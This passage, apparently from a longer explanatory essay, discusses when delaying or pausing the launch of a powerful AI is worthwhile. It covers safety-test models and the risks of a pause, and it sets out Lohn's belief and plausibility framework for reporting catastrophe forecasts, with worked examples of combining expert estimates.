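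Waiting has this value because extinction can't be reversed. If people could switch off a dangerous AI without harm, they could launch it without waiting and learn from the result. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that a society should sometimes delay a transformative technology when its harms are hard to undo. Delay also does irreversible harm, because people die waiting for a cure, but humanity can still launch the AI later.

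Safety tests can lengthen or shorten the wait before an AI is launched. Bostrom models tests that a more dangerous AI is more likely to fail. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average delay from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results justify launching earlier, though the average risk at launch rises slightly. In both cases, people should decide beforehand which results would justify launching and which would justify waiting, instead of fixing a date.

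A real pause may not work like the one in the model. Bostrom warns that development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, that a temporary pause could become permanent, and that computing power could build up during it and make later progress more sudden. Estimates of the value of a pause should include the chance that it fails in these ways, just as estimates of the value of AI should include the chance that AI goes wrong.

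The calculations can also be wrong. In *The AI Dilemma*, a 2024 forum post, Houlden extended Jones's model to cover pauses. He reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had stopped it from finding the best answers. With the corrected code, some pause came out best in cases he had listed.

### Reporting the evidence instead of one probability

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and past cases offer little basis for one. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability does not distinguish randomness from ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One in three is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, depending on the three sides you haven't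 seen.

Lohn calls the strength of the evidence for an event its belief, here 1/6, and what remains after subtracting the evidence against it its plausibility, here 4/6. An expert can report both by dividing a total of 1 into evidence for (*C*), evidence against (*N*) and ignorance (*I*):

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*

Probability = *C*/(*C* + *N*)

The following example adapts one of Lohn's to the 20% and 0.12% forecasts. The division into evidence and ignorance is invented.

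| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.9970 | 20% | 99.8% |
| Sceptic | 0.0006 | 0.4994 | 0.5000 | 0.12% | 50.1% |

These two forecasters agree about the evidence that a catastrophe will happen but disagree about how much evidence there is that it won't, so they should discuss the latter. Their probabilities alone would not reveal this, because the concerned forecaster's 20% could also mean 0.2 for, 0.8 against and no ignorance, which is a much more confident claim.

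Combining such reports is harder than combining probabilities. Suppose two independent experts assign beliefs of 15% and 20% to a catastrophe. If they treat the rest as ignorance, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If they treat the rest as evidence against it, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the other weights, giving a belief of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, giving a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

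A common reply is that a decision implies a number even if nobody states one. A government that allows a launch with a break-even risk of 4.8% is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Belief and plausibility settle whether to allow the launch only when both are on the same side of the break-even risk. If the plausibility were 3%, the launch would be acceptable, and if the belief were 10%, it wouldn't be. The sceptic's belief of 0.06% and plausibility of 50% are on opposite sides, so the government needs another rule. Going by plausibility would forbid nearly anything that people understand poorly, possibly including a long pause, while going by belief would allow any danger that nobody has studied yet.

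The reply is right that a government can't avoid choosing. But the choice implies only that the risk is above or below the break-even point, and a government might refuse a launch for other reasons, such as a lack of consent. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers can show whether waiting is worthwhile. A 4% estimate based on years of testing will probably still be about 4% next year. If it is based mostly on ignorance, a year of research might raise it to 30% or lower it to 0.1%, which is a good reason to do the research before launching.
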